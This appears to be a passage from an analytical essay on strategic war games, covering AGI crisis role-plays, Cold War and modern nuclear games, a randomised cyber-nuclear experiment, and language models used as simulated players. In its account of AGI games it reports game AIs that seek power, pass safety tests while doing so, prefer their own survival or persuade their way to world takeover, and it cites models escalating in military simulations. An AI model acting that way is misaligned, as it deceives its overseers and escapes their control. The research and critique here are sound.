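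The finding on nationalisation largely reflects the facilitators' rulings. When the US team tried to take over a company, the facilitator could demand a check to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of "soft power" to represent the company's lawsuits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that complete nationalisation is more acceptable in China, and largely credit this for China's greater success in coordinating the development of safe AI. They may be right about both countries, but the game cannot confirm a difference that its facilitators assumed.

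A similar problem affects their warning about several actors reaching transformative AI at once. Each team that deploys such a system rolls separately for safety, and a single failure prevents a good outcome. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good outcome is 70% with one team, 49% with two and 34% with three. More competitors increase the danger in the game because the designers treated each deployment as a separate risk. If they had assumed that one company's successful safety research protected everyone, a second or third deployment would have added much less danger.

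Designers also shape the story by choosing which actors to include. When the *Intelligence Rising* team tried adding other actors to its early, unstructured games, those without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. The organiser of another AI game, *The Endgame*, dropped the European Union for much the same reason. In a Berkeley session of that game, the United States and China went to war early. A game designer who played in it argues in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* that including only those two countries may presuppose conflict between them. With several major powers, players could form and change alliances.

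Using only a few teams is defensible, because a few companies and two governments control much of the world's advanced AI and a game with 15 delegations would be hard to run. But if the game has no European or Indian team, players cannot discover that one of them would have mediated.

### Why nobody delayed deployment

The same approach helps interpret the most alarming result from these games, which is that no team ready to deploy radically transformative AI held back because of imminent safety concerns.

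Suppose a team's system has a 60% chance of being safe now, and another turn of safety research would raise that chance to 90%. The team wins if it deploys a safe system before the game ends. Let *c* be the chance that it gets another turn and nobody else wins first. Waiting gives it a 0.9*c* chance of winning, so it should wait only if 0.9*c* > 0.6, or *c* > 2/3. Teams often reached this point on the final turn, when *c* is zero, so anyone playing to win would deploy.

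The rules do not fully explain the players' choices. A player who cared more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning could have refused to deploy, and this would have helped even if a rival was about to deploy. If two systems each have a 60% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 36%. If one team holds back, the chance of a safe outcome rises to 60%. Apparently no team gave up a chance of victory at that point to make the ending safer. That is evidence about the players, even though the rules made this behaviour more likely.

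The finding also doesn't mean that players never slow down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe games in which players paused to allow time to verify safety before reaching the most advanced systems, and say that such caution often prevented disaster. They don't count the teams that faced the later choice, and some games ended before anyone got that far, so we can't calculate even a rough rate of refusal.

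Designers could test how much knowing the final turn affects play by hiding which turn is last. From a certain point on, the facilitator would roll a die after each turn to decide whether the game continued. Economists use this method in experiments on cooperation, because people behave differently when they know a round is the last. If teams still never waited, the deadline would be a less convincing explanation for their not waiting.

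### The facilitator as a player

The rules of an AI game can't cover everything players think of, so the facilitator has to fill the gaps. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that common methods of doing this become unreliable on new problems where we have little experience or data, such as information warfare and regional nuclear war. He gives two main causes. People wrongly assume that adjudicators are impartial controllers when they are "dominant players", and designers treat the players' decisions as the game's main output.

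AGI is a harder case than either of his examples. A facilitator who has to rule on a tank battle can consult records of past battles, but there is no record of how easily a superhuman AI could talk a president into something. In one AI Futures Project game, an AI that was very good at persuasion, though not yet superhuman, could effectively take over the world early on. A participant drew a lesson about persuasion from this, but the lesson depends largely on real AI systems being as persuasive as the ones in the exercise, and the participant was unsure they would be. Another player of the project's game wished its results were less limited by the game master's time to make quick decisions.

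*The Endgame* gave its game master even more freedom. About 40 players acted as AI companies, investors, governments, the public and the AI itself over three rounds. According to the game designer who attended, the rules didn't limit how much a faction could do in a turn. China's players could announce a cyberattack, for example, and it was hard to guess what the game master would allow. The designer proposes a second version in which actions use up resources such as computing power, talent and money.

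This would make rulings more consistent but shift much of the game master's influence to whoever sets the prices. If a chip factory costs more than any team can afford, nobody will build one. The designer also suggests that the AI side should eventually become almost unstoppable unless the whole world unites against it. Players might learn a lot from facing such an opponent, but if the AI won most of the games, that would mainly reflect the strength the designer gave it.

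Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unusually open about this kind of influence. Their three facilitators helped design *Intelligence Rising*, ran the games and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their professional networks. The doctorates they list are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, but they had to rule on military threats and great-power diplomacy, which they admit can be difficult in real time.

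The facilitators' records were also slanted. The form they were asked to complete after each game had a space for the story, but they were also asked to rank eleven themes chosen in advance, including espionage, military threats and competition for research talent. People tend to remember what they are asked about, so the facilitators were less likely to remember events outside those themes when they compared notes, sometimes years later.

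If Downes-Martin is right that adjudicators are players, their rulings are moves and belong in the results too. A report could list every ruling that changed the course of the game, with the player's proposal, the decision and the reason. Other experts could then say which rulings they would have made differently. If the ending depended on one of those rulings, readers would know not to put much weight on that ending.

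### Two premises and two endings

A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's games reports that the humans easily won the first and the AIs easily won the second. In the first, the designers made the US president's team more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects a real one to be. That team led an international agreement to pause AI development. In the second, China was the worried and competent player, and it would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance through AI. The other players in that game, including AI companies and Europe, behaved roughly as people expected their real counterparts to.

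The participant's explanation is plausible. The United States had more computing power and more international influence, so it could offer China a share of the benefits in exchange for a pause. China had little to offer in return because the United States was winning and did not fear AI. It could not even persuade Brazil to support its proposal. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Another person involved thought China could still have pushed harder for a deal early on.

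These are two anecdotes, and the premise may not have been the only difference between the games. In the second game, a random draw set the AI's goals, producing an AI that sought power within some ethical limits and passed the American companies' safety tests. A more benign AI might have allowed the Chinese plan to succeed. The players may also have differed in skill or luck. At most, the two games suggest that which government takes the danger seriously could matter a great deal, and that this should be tested properly.

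Adler's account of playing the AI raises a similar difficulty. His session was meant to explore endings beyond the two in *AI 2027*, but a dice roll gave the AI a preference for its own survival, so some of those endings were already much harder to reach before any player had acted. An observer who saw only that session might credit or blame the human players for an outcome that was due in large part to the dice.

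The dice roll would become useful over enough sessions if the facilitator recorded it each time and kept it from the human players. Because the roll does not depend on who is playing, analysts could compare sessions with well-intentioned AIs to sessions with dangerous ones and see whether governments behaved differently. If they did not, that would suggest that players could not tell the two kinds of AI apart in time.

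### Changing one thing at random

In experimental war games, researchers vary one feature at random, as SIGNAL's designers did with nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one of the largest such games, designed to study how cyber weapons affect decisions about nuclear ones. Some scholars expect that a state will strike first if it fears that hackers could disable its nuclear forces. Others think that this uncertainty makes states more cautious, or that the real danger is overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons.

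Their sample was 580 players in 115 teams, recruited online and at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71% were American and 73% male. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was in a dispute with an equally powerful nuclear neighbour, "Other State", over a territory called Gray Region.

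In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising and claims the territory. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, teams wrote a plan and chose from a preset list of 16 actions, and players completed individual surveys. The game took about three hours. There was no opposing team and no adjudication, and the facilitator told players that the second scenario did not depend on what they had done in the first.

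The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had only an "exploit", a cyber weapon with a high chance of cutting off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some had only a "vulnerability", meaning that Other State had the same weapon against them. Some had both, and some had neither. Every team received two handouts, one about each feature, with nearly identical wording.

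| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Nobody used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with the exploit used them in the second. If the four conditions were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used them, all from the half with the exploit. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about three times in a thousand. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less reliable, because it amounts to about six teams against three. The difference in nuclear alerts in the first scenario could also easily be due to chance.

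The teams' written plans help explain the result. In the second scenario, 43 teams described attacks meant to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Nineteen of them combined the cyber weapon with conventional attacks such as air strikes, while only four planned conventional attacks without it. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the cyber weapon made teams overconfident. Players treated their own weapon as dependable, though the handout stressed that nobody knew how long it would work.

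Vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first, and many of their players said in the surveys that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. But some teams automated the launch decision or gave lower-level commanders the authority to make it. These moves were also dangerous, and a count of nuclear attacks would have missed them.

### What random assignment fixes and what it leaves open

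Random assignment deals with many of the problems that make AGI games hard to interpret. Hawkish players, nuclear experts and people who trust technology were about equally likely to end up in any condition. All the teams also faced the same crisis and had the same list of actions. So if teams with the exploit behave more differently than chance would explain, the exploit is very probably the reason.

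The comparison is valid only within the game. Random assignment doesn't show whether Gray Region resembles a real crisis, and a different scenario might make the effect larger, smaller or zero. The exploit is the best example. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made it stronger than a real one is likely to be, reasoning that if such a powerful exploit had no effect, a weaker one would have none either. It did have an effect, so that reasoning doesn't apply, and we still don't know whether a realistic exploit, which might disable a few launchers for an hour, would embolden anyone. They recommend testing other versions.

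Small details also mattered. The players' booklets mentioned a port in Gray Region, and many teams discussed its importance even though the facilitators never highlighted it. American players in particular found it hard to see why a state would fight for a semi-autonomous region without a strategic asset. If the designers had left the port out, some teams might have cared less about the territory and taken fewer risks to recover it. The port appeared in every condition, so it does not bias the comparison, but it may have affected how often teams chose force.

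Players also changed the scenario in their heads, which researchers cannot fully prevent by controlling what is in the handout. The countries were invented, but 59% of players said they had a real one in mind, with answers ranging from India and Pakistan to Venezuela. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without the exploit still planned a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command system. Some vulnerable teams planned to repair the weakness, although they had no information on how to do it.

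Removing the adjudicator also has a drawback. Nobody's rulings could distort the results, and every team faced the same second scenario. But there was no opponent who could misread a threat or call a bluff, and for Schelling the main attraction of crisis games was having one. Schneider and colleagues were reassured that many teams wrote conditional plans, of the form "if they do this, we'll do that". However, such a plan is easier to write than to carry out after the enemy has done something nobody expected.

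AGI games could use the same method, but it would take a lot of players. Suppose RAND wanted to know whether putting sabotage on the list of courses of action makes groups more likely to recommend it, and expected the share recommending it to rise from 25% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, RAND would need about 55 groups with each list, or 110 in total. At 12 players a group, that is more than 1,300 people. RAND has already run hundreds of AGI exercises, but it has spread them over many scenarios. Schneider and colleagues were able to run nearly ten teams per session on average by using teams of about five and no adjudication.

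Organisers could randomise facilitators in the same way. If groups with similar players and the same scenario escalated twice as often under one facilitator as under another, researchers could estimate how much the facilitator influenced the outcome. Nobody can check an invented AGI crisis against a real one, but researchers can at least check whether a finding holds in scenarios written by other people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to develop and run their own AI role-plays so that they can compare lessons. The comparison would be most useful if some of those designers expected different results.

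## Decisions without real consequences and the record of nuclear war games

If a group in a RAND exercise advises the president to destroy a Chinese data centre, its members never learn how many technicians died in the strike or how many Americans died in the retaliation. No senator calls for their resignation, and no frightened relative rings to ask whether to leave the city. The exercise ends after two hours, while in a real crisis the same people might argue for weeks on very little sleep.

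Players are not necessarily more reckless than governments, because a game also removes some of the pressures that drive governments to use force. Players have no dead soldiers to avenge, no public demanding retaliation, and no upcoming election to make them afraid of looking weak. Exhaustion can make people rash or make them put off a decision. Squeezing weeks into an afternoon leaves players no time to calm down or wait for better intelligence, but it also spares them the rumours and small clashes that might wear out a real cabinet's patience.

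A little algebra shows why the error could go either way. Let *B* be the strategic benefit an official expects from an attack, *P* the pressure to attack from angry voters and impatient generals, and *C* the expected cost in deaths and blame. The official favours the attack if *B* + *P* > *C*. A player feels only a fraction *a* of the cost and a fraction *b* of the pressure, and so compares *B* + *bP* with *aC*. Compared with reality, the game makes the attack more attractive by

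(1 − *a*)*C* − (1 − *b*)*P*

Suppose *C* is 60 and *P* is 40. If players feel a fifth of *C* and half of *P*, the attack looks 28 units better than it would in reality. If they feel four-fifths of *C* and none of *P*, it looks 28 units worse. Nobody can work out *a* and *b* from first principles, so we need evidence from games.

Some evidence on whether games change how people make decisions comes from the players. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran nine games about international crises between 1958 and 1964, and Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, questioned 82 of the 148 senior participants. Of these, 25 said they had been more willing to take risks in the game than they would normally have expected, 9 said less willing and 43 said neither. If games did not tend to shift risk-taking in either direction, a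 split at least as uneven as 25 to 9 would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. The answers about aggressiveness were almost the same.

This is some evidence that games make people bolder, but over half the players noticed no change. Some were recalling a game from six years earlier, and all were comparing how they played with how they believed they would act in a real crisis, which they could have been wrong about. Competition may explain part of the effect. Of 76 players, 27 said that one team generally "won" the game, but only 10 thought that one side's gain was generally the other's loss in real international politics.

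Barringer and Whaley suspected that the lack of real penalties had little effect on how players reached decisions, but might well change what they decided. They also asked players about events from the games. In one game, American and Soviet forces had both intervened in a civil war in Iran. All eight respondents who had played it said this was unlikely in reality. Players of a game about Israel and Egypt were more inclined to believe their own result. Five of seven expected the United States to act as it had in the game, compared with 13 of 56 other respondents.

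### Two Cold War games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each built a game called the "Cold War Game" about the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) uses RAND's archives to compare the two games.

RAND's mathematicians wanted a device for testing strategies. Their players jointly managed 19 countries over two weeks, using pegboards to track armies and simple economies that traded five commodities. Every player could see the others' boards. Olaf Helmer, who helped design the game, compared the player to an "analogue computer" that receives stimuli and produces decisions. Hydrogen bombs had fixed effects; a first attack, for example, destroyed half of a country's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its armed forces.

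In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of game time and also ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought this design was ridiculous and built their own, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round occupied 13 people, including three senior American diplomats, for most of a month. Specialists played the governments they studied and submitted written moves to referees, who could reject a move as infeasible or leak it to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controlled, such as famines and the deaths of important people.

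No player used nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote afterwards that players had felt a "sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

Emery argues that the realism of the social scientists' game engaged players' emotions, and through them their moral intuitions, even though nobody in the surviving records argued in moral terms. He thinks the percentages used in the mathematicians' game hid the suffering and made it easy for players to launch nuclear weapons.

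He also admits that it is "not certain why" the mathematicians' players launched. They may have been bored or curious to see what would happen. The two games differed in so many ways that realism is only one possible explanation. For instance, the referees in the second game could block a move or replay the game from an earlier point with a different decision.

The social scientists' players may also have had little occasion to use nuclear weapons. In the play that Emery describes, the Soviet team chose a "peaceful" foreign policy, and the Western teams spent much of their time on quarrels within NATO. If players never came close to war, the fact that they didn't use nuclear weapons is weak evidence that they would have refused to. Only two of the four rounds were substantial, since the first two lasted just a few days and served partly to test the design.

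The comparison is therefore good evidence that a game's design can change how readily people use nuclear weapons, but weak evidence that emotion made the difference. A researcher could test Emery's explanation by giving many groups the same crisis and changing only one handout. A random half of the groups would get expected losses as percentages, and the other half would read what the same attack would do to people in a particular city.

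### Restraint in the American archives

Davison took the social scientists' format to MIT, and it spread from there. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified and other archival records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972. The players included diplomats, military officers and civilian nuclear strategists. Some were very senior, including McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson.

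Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games, or about 8%. If we treat these games as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 25%. According to Emery, American troops faced serious defeat in both cases, and the participants regretted what had happened.

Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports how often players gave each reason for restraint. They talked about deterrence, meaning fear of retaliation, in 12 games. In nine they argued that nuclear weapons were not militarily necessary or useful, which Pauly calls practicality, and in eight they worried about reputation. They made ethical arguments in three games by one of Ludvik's counts and two by another, and raised concern about setting a precedent in one. Deterrence was the only reason given in five games, and practicality in one, a game about Vietnam. Reputation always came up with another reason,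 so we can't tell whether it would have been enough on its own to restrain players.

Fear of retaliation can't fully explain the players' restraint, because they also held back against opponents without nuclear weapons. In one game, the designers deliberately made small nuclear weapons look attractive and low-risk, but the American team still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack and refused to use them. That refusal is more informative than most because the scenario encouraged nuclear use.

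Other cases of restraint may mean very little. Ludvik complains that Pauly's appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis", and points out that NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The 1965 MIT survey gives more detail on what appears to be the same game, in which the Polish leader Gomulka dies and factions of his party fight for power. Of the 68 people who answered, 63 thought such a struggle would not lead to a direct clash between the two superpowers. If the players agreed, they had no reason to consider a nuclear attack. A fairer rate would count only games in which nuclear use was a serious option. If there were ten such games, the rate would be two in ten rather than two in 26.

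Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. In one excerpt, for example, participants say they saw no real role for nuclear weapons and feared escalation, but Pauly counts only deterrence. Such choices affect the ranking of the reasons but not the number of games in which players used nuclear weapons.

Ludvik and Emery disagree about why there was almost no moral argument in the games. Ludvik takes its absence as evidence that few policymakers shared a "nuclear taboo", a moral barrier to using the weapons at all. Emery thinks that officials learned to keep morality out of professional discussion and expressed it through their choices. Participants would say little about morality under either explanation, so a record of what they said aloud can't settle the disagreement. Private written answers, collected straight after each decision, would be more useful.

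Restraint in a war game doesn't show that officials would hold back in a real crisis, because a game weakens the reasons to use nuclear weapons as well as the reasons not to. The two teams that used them did so to save troops who existed only on paper. A president with real soldiers about to be overrun would feel both the pressure to save them and the horror of the weapon far more strongly. We don't know which would increase more.

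Pauly also found that these senior players were more cautious than non-elite players, such as Stanford undergraduates in similar games in the 1960s. Reddie and Goldblum found little such difference, but hardly any of their players had held high office, so both findings could be right.

### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet, a secret American game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union, was realistic and had senior players, and it ended in general nuclear war. Jones (2026) reconstructs it in *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room.

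The game was based on an idea of Thomas Schelling's. It began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies took part. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions for the American side. Two other men stood in for them to hide their involvement. Schelling ran the control team, which ruled on the moves.

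The Soviet team attacked Bonn with a biological agent, and NATO needed four days to identify the source. Soviet and allied forces then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When the invaders began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides then used larger nuclear weapons against ports and bridges across Europe, and later strategic weapons against military targets, which also damaged cities. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger then ordered the massive strike that NATO doctrine prescribed as the last stage. About half a billion people died in the game.

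Emotion ran high in Proud Prophet too, which is a problem for the theory that realism produces restraint. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post about the game, notes that the players became genuinely angry. Their anger may well have made them more willing to retaliate.

The result is also poor evidence of what Weinberger would have done in a real war. The organisers wanted to test existing plans under stress, so the American side followed NATO doctrine and a modified version of the actual US plan for nuclear war. Someone testing a plan has a reason to carry it through even when the outcome is terrible. According to Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, Weinberger and Vessey came away thinking that many of the strategic concepts were irresponsible or beyond American capabilities. If so, Weinberger's order in the game followed a strategy that he rejected afterwards.

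Players have also repeatedly used nuclear weapons in more recent games. In the CSIS and MIT games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, 3 of 15 runs ended in general nuclear war, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money. But the designers wanted to learn what creates the greatest pressure to use nuclear weapons and what happens after their use (project report, republished by The Republic of Agora, 2024). Their scenario should therefore produce more nuclear use than one about a Polish succession struggle.

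| Games | Situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| RAND mathematicians, 1954 | Struggle for power among 19 countries | More than once |
| RAND social scientists, 1955–56 | Cold War diplomacy | None in 4 rounds |
| Pauly's archived games, 1958–72 | Varied crises | 2 of 26 |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Soviet invasion of West Germany | General nuclear war |
| CSIS and MIT, published 2024 | Chinese invasion of Taiwan | General nuclear war in 3 of 15 |

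The rate of nuclear use varied across these games. Players used nuclear weapons more often when a major war was already under way than in Pauly's mixed set of crises. The mathematicians' game is the obvious exception, but its format was so artificial that it provides little evidence about how governments would act.

### Whether Proud Prophet changed policy

Bracken reports that Weinberger and Vessey immediately threw out several ideas after the game, including early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing before enemy missiles land). American planners had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but in the game the Soviets retaliated massively.

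This account is plausible because the two men with most reason to care had taken part, but the evidence is thin. The Defense Department has released only a heavily redacted after-action report, which omits the findings and their policy implications. Much of the War Room article relies on later accounts by Bracken and by Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Both men know the game well but have reason to remember it as important.

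Any caution in the Reagan administration after Proud Prophet could have come from Reagan himself, who had other reasons to fear nuclear war. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* notes that he had talked of abolishing nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* says the American government's own records confirm how deeply he loathed them. In early 1982, more than a year before Proud Prophet, his aides had him briefed on the nuclear war plan because they thought he knew too little about it.

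Even if Weinberger rejected launch on warning in 1983, his decision would not necessarily have changed the war plans either, because he still had to get the planners to carry it out. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes how military leaders had removed some of the choices that presidential directives required. Planners were supposed to let a president spare certain targets, such as capital cities, but that option did not exist. Launching under attack was also meant to be a choice but had become virtually automatic.

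Historians would need documents from before and after Proud Prophet to establish that it changed policy. Drafts of the war plan that dropped an option in late 1983 and cited the game would be strong evidence. Until such documents appear, historians can fairly conclude only that the game probably impressed its players and may have influenced policy.

### What the absence of nuclear war can confirm

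No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and players in Pauly's games rarely used one. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that war games show how governments would act.

Suppose the 8% from Pauly's games were the true chance of nuclear use in a serious crisis, and that the world had been through ten such crises since 1945. The chance that none of them would lead to nuclear use would be 0.92^10, or about 43%. If the true chance per crisis were only 1%, it would be about 90%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 would therefore be unsurprising at either rate, even though one is eight times the other.

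The historical record can rule out very high rates of nuclear use. In Reddie and Goldblum's games without tailored weapons, players used nuclear weapons at a rate of 73%. If governments did the same, the chance that even three serious crises would all pass without nuclear use would be only about 2%. Real leaders are evidently more careful than those players, unless the world has been very lucky.

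Luck may have helped avert nuclear war. Emery notes that the RAND social scientists' game left out nuclear accidents and launches caused by misperception, and individual officers such as Petrov and Arkhipov may have mattered as much as any cabinet. Leaders may also have avoided wars in which they would have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If so, we can learn from their record how they stay out of such wars, but very little about what they would do once in one, as the players were at the start of Proud Prophet.

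The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the closest we have to a direct check on the games. It ended without nuclear use, but one outcome can't show whether the risk was 1% or 8%. There has been no large nuclear war to compare with the darker games, so we don't know whether real escalation would have continued as it did in the 1983 game.

### Real emotion in an invented crisis

Defenders of war games reply that players can think and feel like decision-makers even though the casualties aren't real. Rautenbach argues in *Play to Prevent* that immersion makes this possible, as do Lin-Greenberg and colleagues.

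There is good evidence that games absorb people. In the MIT survey, 50 of 77 players described their involvement as extreme or intense. Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the games, compared leaving one to waking from a vivid dream. Ludvik recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in Schelling's games, said the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are".

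McNaughton had experienced both war games and a real crisis, so he was probably right that the arguments and confusion felt familiar. But a game can feel like a crisis even if its players make some choices more or less often than real officials would, so we can't tell from his remark whether players chose force as often as Kennedy's advisers would have.

What players feel also matters. When Barringer and Whaley asked players what explained their involvement, 27 of 76 mentioned a personal or professional interest in the problem, 21 mentioned competition between teams and 11 mentioned the fun of the game or the break from everyday concerns. Fear of the consequences was not a main category, though a few such answers may have been counted under "other". Davison's account, by contrast, describes crushing responsibility. Both kinds of player might call their involvement intense, but wanting to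 beat the other team could make someone bolder, while a sense of responsibility could make them more cautious.

Game organisers could study this by varying the stakes they control, though they cannot reproduce the deaths that a real decision might cause. They could tell a randomly chosen half of the groups that they will have to defend their decisions before a panel of former cabinet members. Tecott suggests using virtual reality to make games more lifelike, and researchers could assign that at random too. If players became steadily more cautious as the stakes and realism increased, we would have some reason to expect real cabinets to be more cautious still. If the results were mixed, we still would not know whether games make governments look more or less cautious than they would be.

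### Why AGI players have less to go on

Players in the nuclear games shared a good deal of knowledge before they saw a scenario. They disagreed about strategy, but they all knew that one hydrogen bomb could destroy a city and remembered Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The teams in Proud Prophet had access to written doctrine and war plans, and many of the players had trained for the work they were simulating.

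Players in nuclear war games know what the weapon does, even when they lack an agreed strategy. In a recent workshop game on conflict with nuclear-armed adversaries, the American and allied teams' only agreed framework for developing courses of action was a 2006 document on deterrence, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026). Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, thinks that senior American leaders, especially civilians, need to educate themselves better about managing a nuclear crisis.

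Players in AGI games don't agree even on that. In *Two Moonshots*, they had to decide whether a company had built AGI and what it would mean if it had. Players also have no past AGI crisis to guide them and no established doctrine to follow or reject.

Every reason for restraint that Pauly found in the nuclear records is weaker in an AGI crisis. Fear of retaliation restrains players who can picture the retaliation, but nobody knows how Beijing would respond to the sabotage of a data centre. To judge whether sabotage would work, a player needs to know whether the rival has copied its system elsewhere. Worry about reputation depends on other countries agreeing that an act is shameful, and they have no settled view of which acts in an AI race would be shameful.

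Restraint also takes different forms in nuclear and AGI crises. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and a government can avoid causing one by leaving its weapons alone. In an AI race, the dangerous step might be a training run that looks much like the one before it, and a government that does nothing may be letting it go ahead. An official who postpones every decision would count as cautious in a nuclear game but could allow the catastrophe in an AGI game. Finding that officials hesitate to use nuclear weapons therefore gives us little reason to expect them to stop an AI project in time.

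In an AGI crisis, the people who understand the technology best may not take part in the government's decisions. Governments own their nuclear weapons and employ many of the people who understand them, but much of the knowledge about advanced AI belongs to private companies. Officials could act on a company's claim without being able to check it. Including the company's engineers would help, but they may have an interest in what the officials conclude. A realistic game would have to include that conflict of interest, perhaps by giving the company a separate team with information that it can share, withhold or misrepresent.

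Setting a game in the future adds another difficulty. About a fifth of the MIT players who named unrealistic elements complained about the scenario's assumptions. Barringer and Whaley found that people who had to imagine a world several years ahead tended to fall back on what they knew about the present. They concluded that a scenario should stay close to current reality and introduce as few new assumptions as possible. RAND does this in its AGI exercises, with the drawback that they set a present-day government against a future AI.

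### Nuclear lessons that still apply

Some lessons from the nuclear games don't depend on knowing what the weapon does. Proud Prophet supports Schelling's argument for a separate opposing team. Because other people played the Soviet Union, American planners learned that their limited strikes might not produce the response they expected. Players in an AGI game can't learn this about Beijing's response if they all sit on one committee.

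Proud Prophet also shows the value of following a plan to its end. The American strategy sounded manageable as a series of stages, but its flaws became obvious when players carried out every stage. Governments could test their draft plans for an AGI crisis the same way. If a plan calls for disconnecting data centres, for instance, players should have to continue until hospitals and banks start to fail. A bad ending would show officials which assumption to examine, though it would not prove that the plan would fail in reality.

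Two Cold War games gave opposite results even though RAND built both. Researchers should therefore test any pattern they see in AGI games under different rules and at a different pace before treating it as a fact about governments.

Pauly's study shows how much researchers can learn from old games when organisers keep full records. He could examine players' reasons half a century later because somebody had written down their discussions, and Ludvik could challenge his coding because Pauly published excerpts. The organisers of AGI games could allow the same work by archiving transcripts, with names removed where necessary. A future researcher could then distinguish groups that rejected sabotage because they feared retaliation from those that rejected it because they didn't believe the intelligence.

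The rates of nuclear use in these games cannot be used to estimate how often a government in an AGI crisis would sabotage a data centre, seize an AI company or let a dangerous system run. The rate of two in 26 comes from games in which certain Americans, in certain Cold War scenarios, decided whether to use a weapon they understood.

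## Language models as substitute players

RAND needed 50 people for its four runs of *Robot Insurgency*. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can play every role and start again as soon as the game ends. League and Dawson (2026) estimate in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players can finish hundreds of games in hours, while human games take months to reach dozens. A researcher who needs 299 runs to call a move rare could complete them in one day.

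### What repetition can fix

Suppose real cabinets would order sabotage in 10% of crises of a certain kind, and a model playing a cabinet orders it in 40% of its runs. Let *p* be the cabinets' rate, *q* the model's and *n* the number of runs. If an analyst uses the model's runs to estimate *p*, the expected squared error is

(*q* − *p*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*

More runs reduce only the second term. After ten runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a sensible analyst would not rely on it. After 1,000 runs, the standard error is 1.5 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 43%. The estimate is now precise but still 30 points too high. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compare this to a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale and gets too high a reading however many times he weighs the same steak.

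Games with human players have systematic errors too, because the players are not a real cabinet. But when a model replaces the players, researchers must first infer from the model how people would play, and then infer from that how a government would act. Averaging across different groups of people also partly cancels out their quirks, but averaging many runs of one model does not, because every run shares the same quirks. For this purpose, a study with 1,000 runs of three models has a sample of three.

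### Models compared with national security experts

Early experiments tested models that their makers have since replaced. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

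All five models escalated to some extent, often suddenly, and they tended to build up arms against one another. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably affected this behaviour. Their experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less. They cite Emery's history of the RAND games as earlier evidence that computer models escalate more than people, but the two games he compares in detail both had human players.

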